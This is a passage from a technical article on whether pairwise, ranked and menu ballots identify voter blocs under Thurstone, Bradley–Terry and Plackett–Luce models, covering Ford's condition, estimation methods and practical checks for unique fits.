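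Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) study voters who do make errors, which they model with logistic noise. Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram et al. also find that one comparison per person cannot show which of two responses an egalitarian should prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that the work of Chidambaram et al. motivates richer feedback, in particular "ternary" preferences, which involve three responses instead of two.

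### The best of three

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves what a third alternative adds in the general Thurstone model, where utilities are normally distributed across voters and may be correlated. The paper shows that, even with the zero and unit of utility fixed by convention, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances fit any set of pairwise shares. In the simplest case, all alternatives have the same mean utility, so voters split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are.

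For example, suppose a town has three possible sites for swimming pools, a, b and c, and money to build two. Each resident will use whichever of the two she prefers. Residents' utilities for each site have mean 0 and variance 1, and those for c are independent of those for a and b.

| Correlation between a and b | Share preferring a to b, a to c or b to c | Share choosing c from all three | Average utility with pools at a and b | Average utility with pools at a and c |
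|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 45% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| −0.9 | 50% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The town should build both a and b if they appeal to different people, but only one of them if the same people like both. Pairwise ballots are identical in the three cases, but the share of people who choose c from all three sites differs in each.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that three-way data identify all the means and covariances. Their proof works with the probabilities of rankings of three alternatives, which it obtains from the identity

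Pr(i above j above k) = Pr(j above k) − Pr(j is the best of the three)

The right-hand side requires both pairwise shares and best-of-three choices. With only three alternatives, neither is enough alone, because the model has four free parameters, while the pairwise shares supply three numbers and the best-of-three shares supply two.

The rest of the proof is geometric. With three alternatives, each voter is a point in a plane once the analyst removes the common level of that voter's utilities. For each pair of alternatives, a line marks where the two tie, and the three lines cut the plane into six slices, one for each ranking. The analyst rescales the plane so that voters spread out equally in every direction. The share of voters who prefer one alternative to another then gives the distance from the average voter to the line where those two tie, and the shares of voters in the slices give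 the angles between the lines. With more alternatives, the analyst repeats this for different triples. When two triples have a pair in common, the variance of the difference in utility between those two alternatives must be the same in both, which puts all the triples on one scale.

The theorem requires that no utility difference from a common baseline alternative be completely determined by the others. It also requires utilities to follow a normal distribution, so it doesn't apply to a town split into two separate camps. Ge and colleagues can recover a voter distribution of any shape, but they need known features and linear utilities.

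### Two blocs from pairwise comparisons

Unlinked pairwise comparisons can still reveal blocs. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixture of two Bradley–Terry blocs is generically identifiable from pairwise shares alone if there are at least five alternatives. No voter has to answer more than one question, and the alternatives need no known features.

Four alternatives are too few, because they give six pairwise shares but seven unknowns: three free strengths in each bloc and the size of one bloc. Five alternatives give ten shares and nine unknowns. Having more shares than unknowns does not guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues prove uniqueness with the method they use for full rankings, starting from a single example with five alternatives. Each further alternative adds two unknown strengths, and its comparisons with the earlier alternatives give linear equations for them.

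This is compatible with the negative results because the number of blocs is fixed. Ten shares can determine nine numbers, but not an arbitrary distribution of voter types, which may need any number of parameters. The Bradley–Terry formula also constrains the shares, because a bloc's preference between a and c follows from its preferences between a and b and between b and c. When the ten shares don't fit this pattern for a single bloc, the way they depart from it is evidence about the two blocs. A third bloc would add five more unknowns, and the theorem would no longer apply.

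The indifferent electorate and the evenly divided one remain indistinguishable. Let half the voters have any list of utilities and the other half the same list with the signs reversed. If a voter in the first half prefers a to b with probability 0.9, a voter in the second half does so with probability 0.1, and the average is 0.5. Every pair therefore splits evenly, as it would if nobody had a preference, no matter how many alternatives there are. This is consistent with the theorem because such electorates have measure zero.

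Towns close to this exception are also hard to learn about. If the opposing blocs make up 51% and 49% of voters, every pairwise share is within one percentage point of 50%, and a share based on 10,000 ballots has a standard error of half a percentage point. A group that suspects it is split between opposites should therefore not rely on single comparisons, even though the model is generically identifiable.

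### Choices from menus

A group can ask different voters to choose from menus of different sizes instead of asking everyone about pairs. At most, this would reveal the exact share of voters who would choose each item from every possible menu. Peter Fishburn found a simple example, which Chambers and Turansick reproduce, in which even these shares don't determine how many voters hold each ranking.

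Two electorates face the same four alternatives, and voters make no errors. In the first electorate, half the voters have the ranking a, b, c, d and half have b, a, d, c. In the second, half have a, b, d, c and half have b, a, c, d.

| Menu | First electorate | Second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Any menu with both a and b | Half choose a, half choose b | Half choose a, half choose b |
| Any menu with a but not b | Everyone chooses a | Everyone chooses a |
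| Any menu with b but not a | Everyone chooses b | Everyone chooses b |
| c and d | Half choose c, half choose d | Half choose c, half choose d |

These rows cover all eleven menus of two or more alternatives. The electorates differ only in whether the voters who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, and a voter's choice from a single menu never reveals both preferences.

If the town wants a single winner, this makes no difference, because first-place shares, pairwise majorities and Borda scores are the same in both electorates. It matters if a and b are bus routes, c and d are parks, and the town will build one of each. Suppose each resident gets 3 points if her first choice is built, 2 for her second, 1 for her third and 0 for her last.

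| Package | Points for each half of the first electorate | Points for each half of the second electorate |
|---|---|---|
| a and c | 4 and 2 | 3 and 3 |
| a and d | 3 and 3 | 4 and 2 |
| b and c | 3 and 3 | 2 and 4 |
| b and d | 2 and 4 | 3 and 3 |

Every package averages 3 points, so a council that cares only about the average can choose any of them. A council that wants to treat both halves equally should choose a with d, or b with c, in the first electorate, and a with c, or b with d, in the second. It cannot tell from menu data which electorate it has, but it could find out by asking voters who prefer a whether they also prefer c or d.

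An analyst might instead rule out some rankings in advance. Chambers and Turansick's limit on how many can remain, (n − 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2 for n alternatives, is one more than the number of independent shares in the data. A menu with s items provides s − 1 independent shares, because the shares add up to 100%. With four alternatives, the six pairs provide 6, the four triples 8 and the full menu 3, for a total of 17. If K rankings remain, the analyst must find K − 1 unknown shares, since these also add up to 100%, so at most 18 of the 24 rankings can remain.

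Staying below the limit is necessary but not sufficient, since Fishburn's example uses only four rankings and is still not identified. Chambers and Turansick give a sufficient condition. Menu shares determine how many voters rank exactly a given set of alternatives above a given one. For instance, the share of voters who put b first and a second is the share who choose a from {a, c, d} minus the share who choose it from {a, b, c, d}. If only one permitted ranking fits such a description, the analyst knows that ranking's share, can subtract it, and can look for another ranking that is now the only one left to fit some description. The distribution is identified if this process can continue until no rankings are left. In Fishburn's example the process cannot start, because every description that fits any of the four rankings fits two of them.

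Some restrictions that pass the test have a natural interpretation. Suppose we order the plans from cheap to expensive and the voters from thrifty to generous, and each pair of plans switches order at most once in the voters' rankings as we move along the line of voters. Then at most 11 rankings of five plans are possible, and their shares are identified. Assuming only that no two voters have exactly opposite rankings still allows up to 60 of the 120 rankings, which is above the limit of 50. To make the data sufficient, the group may therefore have to assume much more about its members than it knows.

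### Short ballots for two Plackett–Luce blocs

A Plackett–Luce model allows every ranking but restricts their proportions, so a few kinds of short ballot can be enough to identify the model. Zhao and Xia, in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, determine which combinations are enough when there are two blocs and at least four alternatives.

| Ballots | Are two blocs identifiable? |
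|---|---|
| Each voter's top two | No |
| First choices, and comparisons of every pair | No |
| Rankings of every set of three | No |
| Each voter's top three | Yes |
| Each voter's top two, and comparisons of every pair | Yes |
| Single choices from every set of two, three and four | Yes |
| Rankings of every set of four | Yes |

The negative results follow from a general rule. If some voters rank their top l₁ alternatives and others rank sets of up to l₂, a mixture of k blocs is not identifiable when l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2k − 1, however many alternatives there are. (For top places alone, l₂ counts as 1.) As in the theorem about full rankings, this means only that some electorates have an equivalent. Under this rule, two blocs are not identifiable from pairwise comparisons, but by Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the electorates that have an equivalent are negligible when there are five or more alternatives.

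Single choices can replace rankings because the subtraction that works for menus also works here. Suppose a bloc's strengths for a, b, c and d are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Its members choose b from {b, c, d} with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and from all four with probability 0.3. The difference, 0.2, is the probability that a comes first and b second, which matches the Plackett–Luce formula, 0.4 × 0.3/0.6. Subtraction also works for the two blocs' combined totals, so the analyst can calculate the top-two shares without asking anyone for a second choice.

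Zhao and Xia use this to keep ballots short when there are many alternatives. They divide the alternatives into groups of four with one member in common, so ten alternatives need only three groups. Each voter makes one choice from at most four items. The common alternative puts the strengths from different groups on one scale. The analyst must also match the blocs in one group to those in the next. If the blocs differ in size, the analyst can match them by size. If they are equally large, the groups need a second alternative in common, whose strength relative to the first differs between the blocs.

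More blocs require somewhat longer ballots. If k blocs are generically identifiable from full rankings of m′ alternatives, they are also generically identifiable from top-l₁ ballots combined with rankings of sets of l₂, as long as l₁ + l₂ is at least m′. Up to six blocs are generically identifiable from full rankings of eight alternatives, so a group could instead collect some top-four ballots and some rankings of sets of four.

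All these results assume that the type of ballot a voter fills in does not depend on her bloc. An organiser can ensure this by assigning ballots at random. If voters choose how many places to fill, and members of one bloc tend to stop after their first choice, the ballots that list three places over-represent the other bloc.

### Features and response times

Known features can reduce the number of unknowns. If a voter's utility is a weighted sum of features, the analyst estimates one weight per feature instead of one strength per alternative, and can predict how people will rank alternatives that were not on the ballot. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, prove that the weights are identifiable exactly when the matrix of feature differences between alternatives, collected over all voters, has full row rank. This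 means that no feature's differences are a linear combination of the other features' differences.

Their example has two buyers, with normalised incomes of 0.5 and 1, and two cars. The first car has a price of 0.6 and a fuel economy of 0.2, and the second has a price of 1 and a fuel economy of 0.5. A buyer's utility is her income multiplied by a weighted sum of price and fuel economy. With weights of −1 and 8/3, buyers dislike a high price but value fuel economy, and the first car is worth 0.2 less than the second to the poorer buyer and 0.4 less to the richer one. With weights of 1 and 0, buyers like a high price and ignore fuel economy, but the two gaps are the same.

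The two pairs of weights make the same predictions for new buyers choosing between these two cars, but opposite predictions about a third car with the price of the second and the fuel economy of the first. The manufacturer could find out which pair is right by adding the third car to the survey. Asking more people to choose between the original two would not help, because those cars differ in both price and fuel economy.

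Two blocs with features are also identifiable if the rank condition holds, there are at least four alternatives, and some voters submit full rankings. However, a weighted sum of features may describe preferences badly. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a linear model fitted to comparisons can rank one alternative above another even if every voter prefers the second. This can happen because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and getting a unanimous one wrong can improve the fit to the others. A model with a separate utility for each alternative avoids this problem if the ballots cover every pair.

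Recording response times requires nothing extra from voters. Halpern and colleagues note that the time a person takes to choose can indicate how strongly she feels, and they cite recent work by Echenique, Fallah and Jordan that uses response times to estimate preferences. If people decide faster when the utility gap between the options is larger, an indifferent electorate will take longer to decide than a strongly divided one, even though both vote 50–50.

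Using response times to measure average welfare requires an assumption about how each voter's time relates to the strength of their preference, because a slow reader may look indifferent and a quick one passionate. The group could first ask everyone an easy question to measure their usual speed, but this replaces the assumption of a common noise scale with another assumption about how to compare people. In a real election, voters who knew that quick answers counted for more would have a reason to hurry. Response times seem better suited to surveys, where respondents have less to gain from the result.

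### The burden on voters

Sorting ten alternatives by comparing two at a time takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, while choosing the best of three takes two. Zhao and Xia point out that voters often lack the information to rank every alternative. In one of their examples, a diner can rank three restaurants but knows nothing about a fourth. If she has to submit a full ranking, she must invent part of it, and the model will treat the invented part as her preference.

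The lowest places on a ballot may also add little information. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues with ten alternatives and ten features, estimates from voters' top seven choices were almost as accurate as those from full rankings.

Linked questions can make vote shares less precise when the total number of answers is fixed. Suppose a group collects 1,000 answers. If 1,000 people each answer one question, a 50% vote share has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If 500 people each answer two, the standard error of the overall share is between 1.6 and 2.2 points, depending on how closely each person's two answers agree. A group should therefore ask each person more than once if it needs to find blocs, but ask more people instead if it needs only vote shares.

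Linking answers also leaves few ballots for each combination of questions. Ten alternatives form 45 pairs, and a voter can be asked about two different pairs in 990 ways, so 1,000 voters would provide about one ballot per combination. Known features or a small number of parametric blocs allow the analyst to pool these ballots. Without such a model, the group should link a few carefully chosen questions instead of covering all of them.

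A practical compromise is to give a long ballot to a sample of voters and a short one to the rest. The short ballots give precise estimates of the vote shares, and the long ones show which opinions go together. The organiser should draw the sample at random and follow up those who do not reply, because people who volunteer for a long ballot may not be typical of their town.

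## Fitting the model and testing whether the answer is unique

After the vote, the analyst looks for the parameter values that make the ballots most probable. There may be one best set of values, many equally good sets, or none, because the fit keeps improving as some utility grows without limit. When all voters share one set of utilities, the analyst can tell which case applies by a simple inspection of the ballots. There is no equally simple test for a model with several blocs, so the analyst has to rely on several imperfect checks.

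### Ford's condition

The American mathematician Lester Ford solved the problem for the Bradley–Terry model in 1957. *Ford's condition* holds if, however we split the alternatives into two groups, each group has a member that some ballot ranks above a member of the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from i to j whenever some ballot ranks i above j, we can get from any alternative to any other by following arrows.

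Suppose that 100 voters compare plans a and b, and 60 choose a. Another 100 compare c and d, and 70 choose c. Nobody compares a or b with c or d. The best-fitting strengths have a ratio of 3 to 2 for a and b, and 7 to 3 for c and d. Strengths of 3, 2, 7 and 3 for a, b, c and d therefore fit exactly as well as 30, 20, 7 and 3, but c ranks first with the first set and a ranks first with the second. The ratio of a's strength to c's is *undetermined*, because every value gives the same likelihood.

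The condition also fails if one alternative always wins. Suppose 100 voters rank a, b and c, all of them put a first, and 60 put b above c. If a's strength is R times the combined strength of b and c, the probability that all 100 put a first is (R/(R + 1))¹⁰⁰. This is 0.37 for R = 100, 0.990 for R = 10,000 and 0.9999 for R = 1,000,000. A larger R always fits better, so R has no finite estimate.

An infinite estimate is less of a problem than an undetermined one. The 100 ballots clearly show that a is the best plan, and they set a lower limit on its lead. If a's chance of coming first on a ballot were below 0.97, it would come first on all 100 less than 5% of the time. The ballots set no upper limit, so the town cannot say how large a's advantage is. In the example with two separate pairs, the town cannot even tell whether a is better than c.

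Software may hide the difference by printing whatever large number it had reached when it stopped. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, say that when a fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist. They recommend following the arrows before fitting anything, and sorting each pair of alternatives into one of three classes:

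| Routes along the arrows | Best-fitting probability that i beats j |
|---|---|
| From i to j and from j to i | Strictly between 0 and 1 |
| From i to j only | 1 |
| None in either direction | Undetermined |

Both faults can occur together. Suppose that in a knockout contest a beats b, c beats d, and a then beats c. Routes lead from a to everyone else, so a is the winner and its fitted chance of beating any rival is 1. No route links b with c or d, so b may be anywhere from second best to worst.

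*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes that organisers cannot check Ford's condition in advance, because it depends on the results as well as on which alternatives voters compare. A plan that avoids last place on an average of one ballot in a thousand has a 61% chance of coming last on all of 500 ballots, in which case its estimated utility runs to minus infinity. With 2,498 ballots the chance is still 8%. Changing the normalisation does not help. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the same condition is necessary and sufficient whether the analyst makes the strengths add up to 1 or fixes the zero of the utilities.

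A model with additional parameters may need more than Ford's condition to have a unique answer. Butler and Whelan describe a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which being presented first multiplies an option's odds by γ. If every ballot paper prints plan a above plan b, the votes determine only γ times the ratio of the two strengths. A 60% share for a may then mean that people like it more or that they tend to tick the first box. Ford's condition holds because each plan wins some votes, but we can't tell which plan people prefer. Printing the plans in random order solves this.

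### Three theorems about the best fit

Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2012) extend Ford's result to other kinds of noise. Their first theorem shows that the log-likelihood is a concave function of the utilities when the noise has a fixed shape and a *log-concave* density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never bends upwards. Normal and Gumbel noise both qualify. The paper also lists Cauchy noise, but this is a mistake, because the logarithm of its density bends upwards in the tails.

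A voter reports the ranking a, b, c if uₐ + εₐ exceeds u_b + ε_b, which exceeds u_c + ε_c. These inequalities are linear in the utilities and the noise. By a theorem of Prékopa, the probability that such inequalities hold has a concave logarithm, and the sum of these logarithms over all the ballots is also concave. A concave function cannot have two separate peaks, so an algorithm that keeps climbing will approach the highest value from any starting point. Azari Soufiani and colleagues also estimated the variances of the noise for the sushi rankings, and this guarantee does not hold in that case.

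The second theorem sets one utility to 0 and states that the set of best-fitting values is bounded if and only if Ford's condition holds. Suppose 100 voters rank three plans. Equal utilities would give each ranking a probability of 1/6, and all the ballots together a probability of (1/6)¹⁰⁰. The best fit must do at least as well, so it must give every ballot cast at least this probability. If even one ballot ranks b above a, then a's lead over b in the Plackett–Luce model is at most 100 × ln 6, or about 179. This limit is too loose to be a useful estimate, but it means the lead is finite. Under Ford's condition, a chain of such limits connects any two plans, so all the utilities are bounded once one is set to 0.

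According to the paper, the set of best-fitting values is unbounded if the condition fails. This is true for the two separate pairs, where the values form an infinite line, but if one alternative always wins, there are no best-fitting values.

The third theorem matters most for a decision because it can show that the order is unique even when the utilities are not. All the best-fitting values give the same order if none of them contains a tie. To check for a tie between a and b, the analyst can fit the model again with their utilities forced to be equal. If the highest log-likelihood falls, no best-fitting value has such a tie.

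| Ballots | Forced tie | Fall in the log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 625 voters choose a over b, 375 choose b | a and b | 31.6 |
| 501 voters choose a over b, 499 choose b | a and b | 0.002 |
| The two separate pairs | a and c | 0 |
| 100 voters put a first, 60 of them put b second | a and b | About 90 |

Any fall in the log-likelihood shows that all the best-fitting values put the two plans in the same order. For that order to be statistically significant at the 95% level, a common rule requires a fall of at least about 1.9. The last row shows that the test also works when no best-fitting value exists, if the analyst compares the forced tie with the limit that the log-likelihood approaches.

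A unique best fit can also contain a tie. If three voters rank the plans a > b > c, b > c > a, and c > a > b, Ford's condition holds and the only best fit gives all three plans the same strength, so no plan wins.

The theorems do not extend to mixtures. Listing the blocs of the best-fitting two-bloc mixture in the opposite order does not change the fit. If the log-likelihood were concave, the parameters halfway between the two orderings would fit equally well. But both blocs are identical at that point, so a single bloc would fit as well as two. Therefore, whenever two blocs fit better than one, the log-likelihood has at least two peaks, and it may have others that represent quite different electorates.

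### Estimation methods

The best fit of a Bradley–Terry model makes each alternative's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. Ford's algorithm starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces γᵢ with

(wins of i) / Σⱼ nᵢⱼ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times that voters compared i and j. Butler and Whelan describe it as slow but reliable, provided that the estimates exist.

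*Expectation–maximisation* fits a model with hidden quantities by estimating those quantities from the current parameters, updating the parameters from the estimates, and repeating. In a model with normal noise, the hidden quantities are the utilities that voters perceived. Azari Soufiani and colleagues draw these utilities at random, subject to the order on each ballot, and set the utility of each alternative to the average of its draws. With 100 rounds, this took 13.3 seconds per voter on an ordinary computer of the time, or about an hour for the election with 280 voters. A group that needs only the order of the alternatives can stop sooner. In simulations with five or ten alternatives, at most three rounds were usually enough.

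In a mixture model, the hidden quantity is each voter's bloc. The algorithm calculates the probability that each ballot came from each bloc, then fits each bloc's parameters to all the ballots, weighted by these probabilities. It has to go through every ballot in every round, and it may stop at a local maximum of the likelihood that is not the global maximum.

The *method of moments* instead compares a few summary statistics with the model's predictions. For two Plackett–Luce blocs and four alternatives, Zhao and colleagues (2016) use 20 statistics: the four first-place shares, the shares of the twelve possible ordered top-two pairs, and the shares of four full rankings. The algorithm chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the observed and predicted shares. It reads the ballots only once, so it is fast when there are many voters.

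Zhao and colleagues (2018) apply the same idea to blocs with normal noise, using pairwise shares and the frequencies of a few rankings of three alternatives. They also test a "sandwich" algorithm that takes the result of the method of moments as the starting point for expectation–maximisation. Both papers simulated electorates with known parameters:

| | 2016 | 2018, smaller test | 2018, larger test |
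|---|---|---|---|
| Blocs and alternatives | 2 and 4 | 2 and 6 | 4 and 15 |
| Noise | Gumbel | Normal | Normal |
| Simulated datasets | 2,000 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Rival to the method of moments | Expectation–maximisation, 10 or 20 rounds | Sandwich, 10 rounds | Sandwich, 5 rounds |
| Faster method | Moments | Moments | Moments |
| More accurate method | Moments, with more than 1,000 rankings | Sandwich | Sandwich |
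| Typical error per utility, sandwich | Not tested | 0.25 on a range of 5 | 0.52 on a range of 10 |

For their 2016 result, Zhao and colleagues stopped expectation–maximisation after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not it had converged, to keep the running times comparable. Its error did not fall as the number of rankings grew, which is consistent with stopping too early. The result therefore does not show that the method of moments is more accurate than maximum likelihood, but it is still relevant to an analyst with little computing time.

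The errors in the 2018 tests are large enough to change a close decision, such as the one in electorate A from the discussion of blocs, where plan a led by an average of only 0.105. The measure of error also weights each bloc by its size, so a method can score well while misjudging a small bloc, even when that bloc decides which plan has the highest average welfare, as in electorate B.

Using summary statistics can also destroy identifiability. The 2018 paper proves that its basic method of moments approaches the true parameters if the mixture is identifiable. But that version uses only pairwise shares, so the proof holds only if those shares identify the mixture, which is a stronger requirement than identifiability from full rankings. For example, the algorithm cannot tell two equally large blocs with opposite utilities from a single indifferent bloc, even if full rankings would distinguish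 them.

Zhao and colleagues (2018) also fitted their models to 209 real sets of rankings. By AIC, a mixture of Plackett–Luce blocs was better than a single bloc for 90% of the datasets. By BIC, which usually penalises extra parameters more heavily, it was better for 66%. With normal noise, the figures were 60% by AIC and 40% by BIC. Whether an analyst concludes that an electorate has blocs may therefore depend on the assumed noise and the criterion, and neither criterion tests whether the blocs are unique.

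### Breaking rankings into pairs

*Rank-breaking* saves time by replacing each ranking with pairwise comparisons. The ballot a, b, c becomes "a above b", "a above c" and "b above c", and the analyst fits the model as if three different people had supplied these answers. *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues) combined this with the method of moments for the Plackett–Luce model. The choice of which pairs to keep determines whether the estimates are *consistent*, meaning that they approach the truth as the number of ballots grows.

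*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) shows exactly which pairs of places in a full ranking give a consistent estimate. With Plackett–Luce noise, the analyst may use all the pairs, or only those that compare the first place with every lower place, or the second place with every lower place, and so on. Pairs with the same higher place must have equal weight. With normal noise, the estimate is consistent only if the analyst uses every pair with equal weight.

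In the Plackett–Luce model, we can compare two alternatives by their first-place shares because the ratio of those shares equals the ratio of the alternatives' strengths. Last-place shares don't have this property.

Suppose plans a, b and c have strengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each voter vetoes one plan. The ranking probabilities given at the start imply that a comes last on 16.1% of ballots, b on 32.5% and c on 51.4%. If the analyst turns each veto into two comparisons that the vetoed plan loses, a beats b 32.5 times for every 16.1 times it loses to b. The estimated ratio of their strengths is then 2.02, but the true ratio is 1.67.

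This error can change the winner. Suppose other voters compare b with a fourth plan, d, whose strength is 0.55. The analyst correctly estimates that d is 1.83 times as strong as b, but also estimates that a is 2.02 times as strong as b. The analyst therefore ranks a above d, although d is the best of the four. More ballots would make the analyst more confident in this ranking. The ballots contain enough information to identify the right order, so the error comes from the estimator, not the model.

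*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) explains which pairs are safe to use when ballots are incomplete. A *separator* is an alternative for which the ballot shows exactly which others rank above it and which rank below it, with at least one below. The analyst keeps the comparisons between each separator and everything below it, all with equal weight. In the paper's example with six alternatives, a ballot reveals the order of 13 pairs. The separators are the first and fifth alternatives, which give five safe pairs and one safe pair respectively, so only 6 of the 13 are safe. A veto has no separator, so it provides no safe pairs.

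The analyst could avoid the problem by calculating the exact probability of each ballot, but this can be slow. Khetan and Oh note that if a voter reports only which alternative is in position p, the direct calculation adds up the probabilities of (p − 1)! orderings of the alternatives above it. If the voter reports only the last of ten alternatives, the calculation covers 362,880 orderings for that ballot.

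Even consistent rank-breaking loses some precision. Zhao and Xia simulated full rankings of ten alternatives and averaged the results over 50,000 trials. With large Plackett–Luce datasets, Khetan and Oh's method was the fastest and least accurate. Two rounds of a spectral algorithm by Maystre and Grossglauser, which doesn't break the rankings into separate pairs, were the slowest and most accurate. Zhao and Xia's own method, which gives more weight to pairs with similar utilities, was in between. With normally distributed noise, their method was faster and more accurate than an earlier method of moments.

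The analyst also has to correct the standard errors, which will usually be too small if they ignore the dependence between comparisons by the same voter. One ranking of ten alternatives becomes 45 pairwise comparisons, but these contain less information than 45 comparisons by different voters. For this reason, *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) treats the likelihood built from such comparisons as deliberately misspecified.

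### Six checks for uniqueness

Zhao and colleagues (2016) warn that checking whether fitted blocs are unique can be computationally hard, and they leave an efficient method as an open question. The six checks below are practical substitutes, starting with the one that takes the least effort. Any of them can reveal a problem, but passing all six does not prove that the blocs are unique.

The analyst can start by comparing the number of free parameters in the model with the number of free probabilities in the ballots. A mixture of k Plackett–Luce blocs over m alternatives has km − 1 free parameters, and full rankings have m! − 1 free probabilities. With three blocs and three alternatives, there are eight parameters but only five probabilities, so a typical electorate has infinitely many equivalents. The number of probabilities depends on the ballots that voters actually fill in. If they only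 name their favourite of four plans, there are three free probabilities, too few for the seven parameters of two blocs. Having as many probabilities as parameters does not guarantee a unique answer. Two blocs and three alternatives have five of each, but electorates A and B still produce the same ballots.

The next check is the *rank of the Fisher information matrix*. The analyst calculates how quickly each ballot probability changes with each parameter, and the matrix combines these rates. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which a small change in the parameters affects the ballot probabilities. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that has no effect, to a first approximation. Zhao and colleagues (2022) note that the standard Plackett–Luce model always has at least one zero eigenvalue, because adding a constant to every utility leaves those probabilities unchanged. After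 normalisation, the rank should equal the number of free parameters.

In electorate A the rank is four, but there are five parameters. This agrees with the picture of a line through the bowl-shaped curve, where turning the line slightly gives a slightly different pair of blocs with the same ballots. Rounding errors make the zero eigenvalue tiny instead of exactly zero, so the analyst should compare it with the others. An eigenvalue that is small but truly nonzero means that the ballots contain little information about that direction.

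Full rank rules out other nearby parameter values that predict the same ballots, but not distant ones. In the earlier example of two mirror-image electorates with normal noise, the matrix has full rank if the council knows the exact size of the smaller bloc. Yet both electorates have blocs of the same sizes and predict the same ballots, even though plan a's average advantage is positive in one and negative in the other.

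The check can also raise a false alarm. When two equally large blocs differed by a small amount ε, the share of ballots with matching answers was 0.5 + 2ε². The slope of this share is zero at ε = 0, so the matrix loses rank there, even though the size of ε could be estimated from enough ballots.

*Restarting the algorithm from many points* can find equally good answers that are far apart. The analyst puts the blocs from each run in a standard order and compares the results. If two runs reach the same log-likelihood with different blocs, the answer is not unique. For the town's three plans, a run that starts at A will stay there, and so will one that starts at B. If the runs reach different log-likelihoods, the lower ones are stuck at local maxima. Zhao and colleagues (2018) found expectation–maximisation sensitive to its starting point, so some runs are likely to get stuck.

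The analyst should let every run converge, because runs that stop early can differ even when the best fit is unique. It also helps to start some runs from electorates that favour different decisions. Even if all the runs agree, there may be another peak that none of them reached.

*Profiling the likelihood* examines the quantity the decision depends on, such as the average utility gap between plans a and b. The analyst fixes this gap at a series of values, refits everything else each time, and plots the highest log-likelihood for each value. With 625 votes for a and 375 for b, the curve peaks clearly at 0.51, and gaps from about 0.38 to 0.64 have log-likelihoods within 1.9 of the maximum. If one plan always wins, the curve rises towards a ceiling and gives only a lower limit on the size of the gap. In the town with two possible electorates, the curve is flat because the ballots fit any average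 advantage for a equally well.

A flat profile matters only if the flat part includes values that would lead to different decisions. A sharp peak may come from an assumption rather than from the ballots. For example, if the analyst assumes that all voters have the same noise scale, the profile for the average gap can have a sharp peak even though the ballots contain no evidence for that assumption. A false peak can also appear if the algorithm fails to find the best fit at some of the fixed values.

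A Bayesian analyst can *compare the prior with the posterior*, the probability distributions of the parameters before and after seeing the ballots. If the distribution of the gap between a and c is the same in both, the analyst has learned nothing about that gap from the ballots. But a change does not prove that the ballots are informative about it. For example, suppose the two separate pairs from before have so many ballots that the gap between a and b is known to be ln(3/2) and the gap between c and d is known to be ln(7/3), and each utility has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

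| Gap between a and c | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that c is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 1.41 | 50% |
| Posterior | −0.22 | 1.00 | 59% |

The posterior is narrower and favours c, although nobody compared a or b with c or d. It favours c because c beats its rival by more than a does, and the prior treats the two rivals as equally good on average. A better test is to change the prior. Doubling the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 also doubles the posterior's, and lowers the probability that c is better to 54%. Infinitely many ballots of the same kind would not remove this dependence on the prior. Azari Soufiani and colleagues remark that any prior seems hard to justify in many social choice problems.

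Finally, the analyst can *refit simulated ballots* by generating ballots from the fitted model, in the same number and of the same kind as the real ones, and fitting the model to them. The analyst repeats this several hundred times and records how often the resulting decision is the best one for the parameters used in the simulation. Widely scattered estimates or frequent wrong decisions are a sign of failure.

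Simulation can also help distinguish a lack of identifiability from a lack of ballots. If the analyst simulates 100 times as many ballots, ordinary sampling error should shrink to about a tenth of its original size. If the estimates remain just as scattered, the model is probably unidentifiable or nearly so.

Sampling error alone can be considerable. Azari Soufiani and colleagues repeatedly fitted a normal model to random halves of the 280 ballots in their 15-candidate election. The rankings from half the ballots had an average Kendall correlation of just over 0.4 with the ranking from all of them, so they agreed on about 70% of candidate pairs on average. They fixed the variances, which made the log-likelihood concave, so the disagreement does not suggest multiple peaks.

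Accurate results on simulated ballots show only that the fitting procedure works for the parameter values used to generate them. The analyst should therefore repeat the simulation with other values that fit the real ballots almost as well, especially values that favour a different decision. The simulation also assumes that the model is correct. If real voters behave differently, a procedure that recovers the simulated blocs perfectly may still find blocs in the real ballots that do not exist.

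## Choosing when several sets of preferences fit equally well

Sometimes the checks show that the ballots do not identify the decision, and the group cannot get better ballots. For example, the vote may be over, or the analyst may have only anonymous totals from someone else's survey. The group still has to choose, and it can rely on quantities that the ballots do determine, guard against the worst case, or use beliefs from other sources. These approaches can lead to different choices.

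### One vote share, two electorates

Suppose voters choose between plans x and y, with logistic noise on the same scale for everyone. In a divided electorate, 60% of voters choose y with probability 0.9 and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.01. Plan y wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 54.4% of the votes. The utility gap in favour of y is ln 9 = 2.20 for the first bloc and ln(0.01/0.99) = −4.60 for the second, so the average gap is

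0.6 × 2.20 − 0.4 × 4.60 = −0.52

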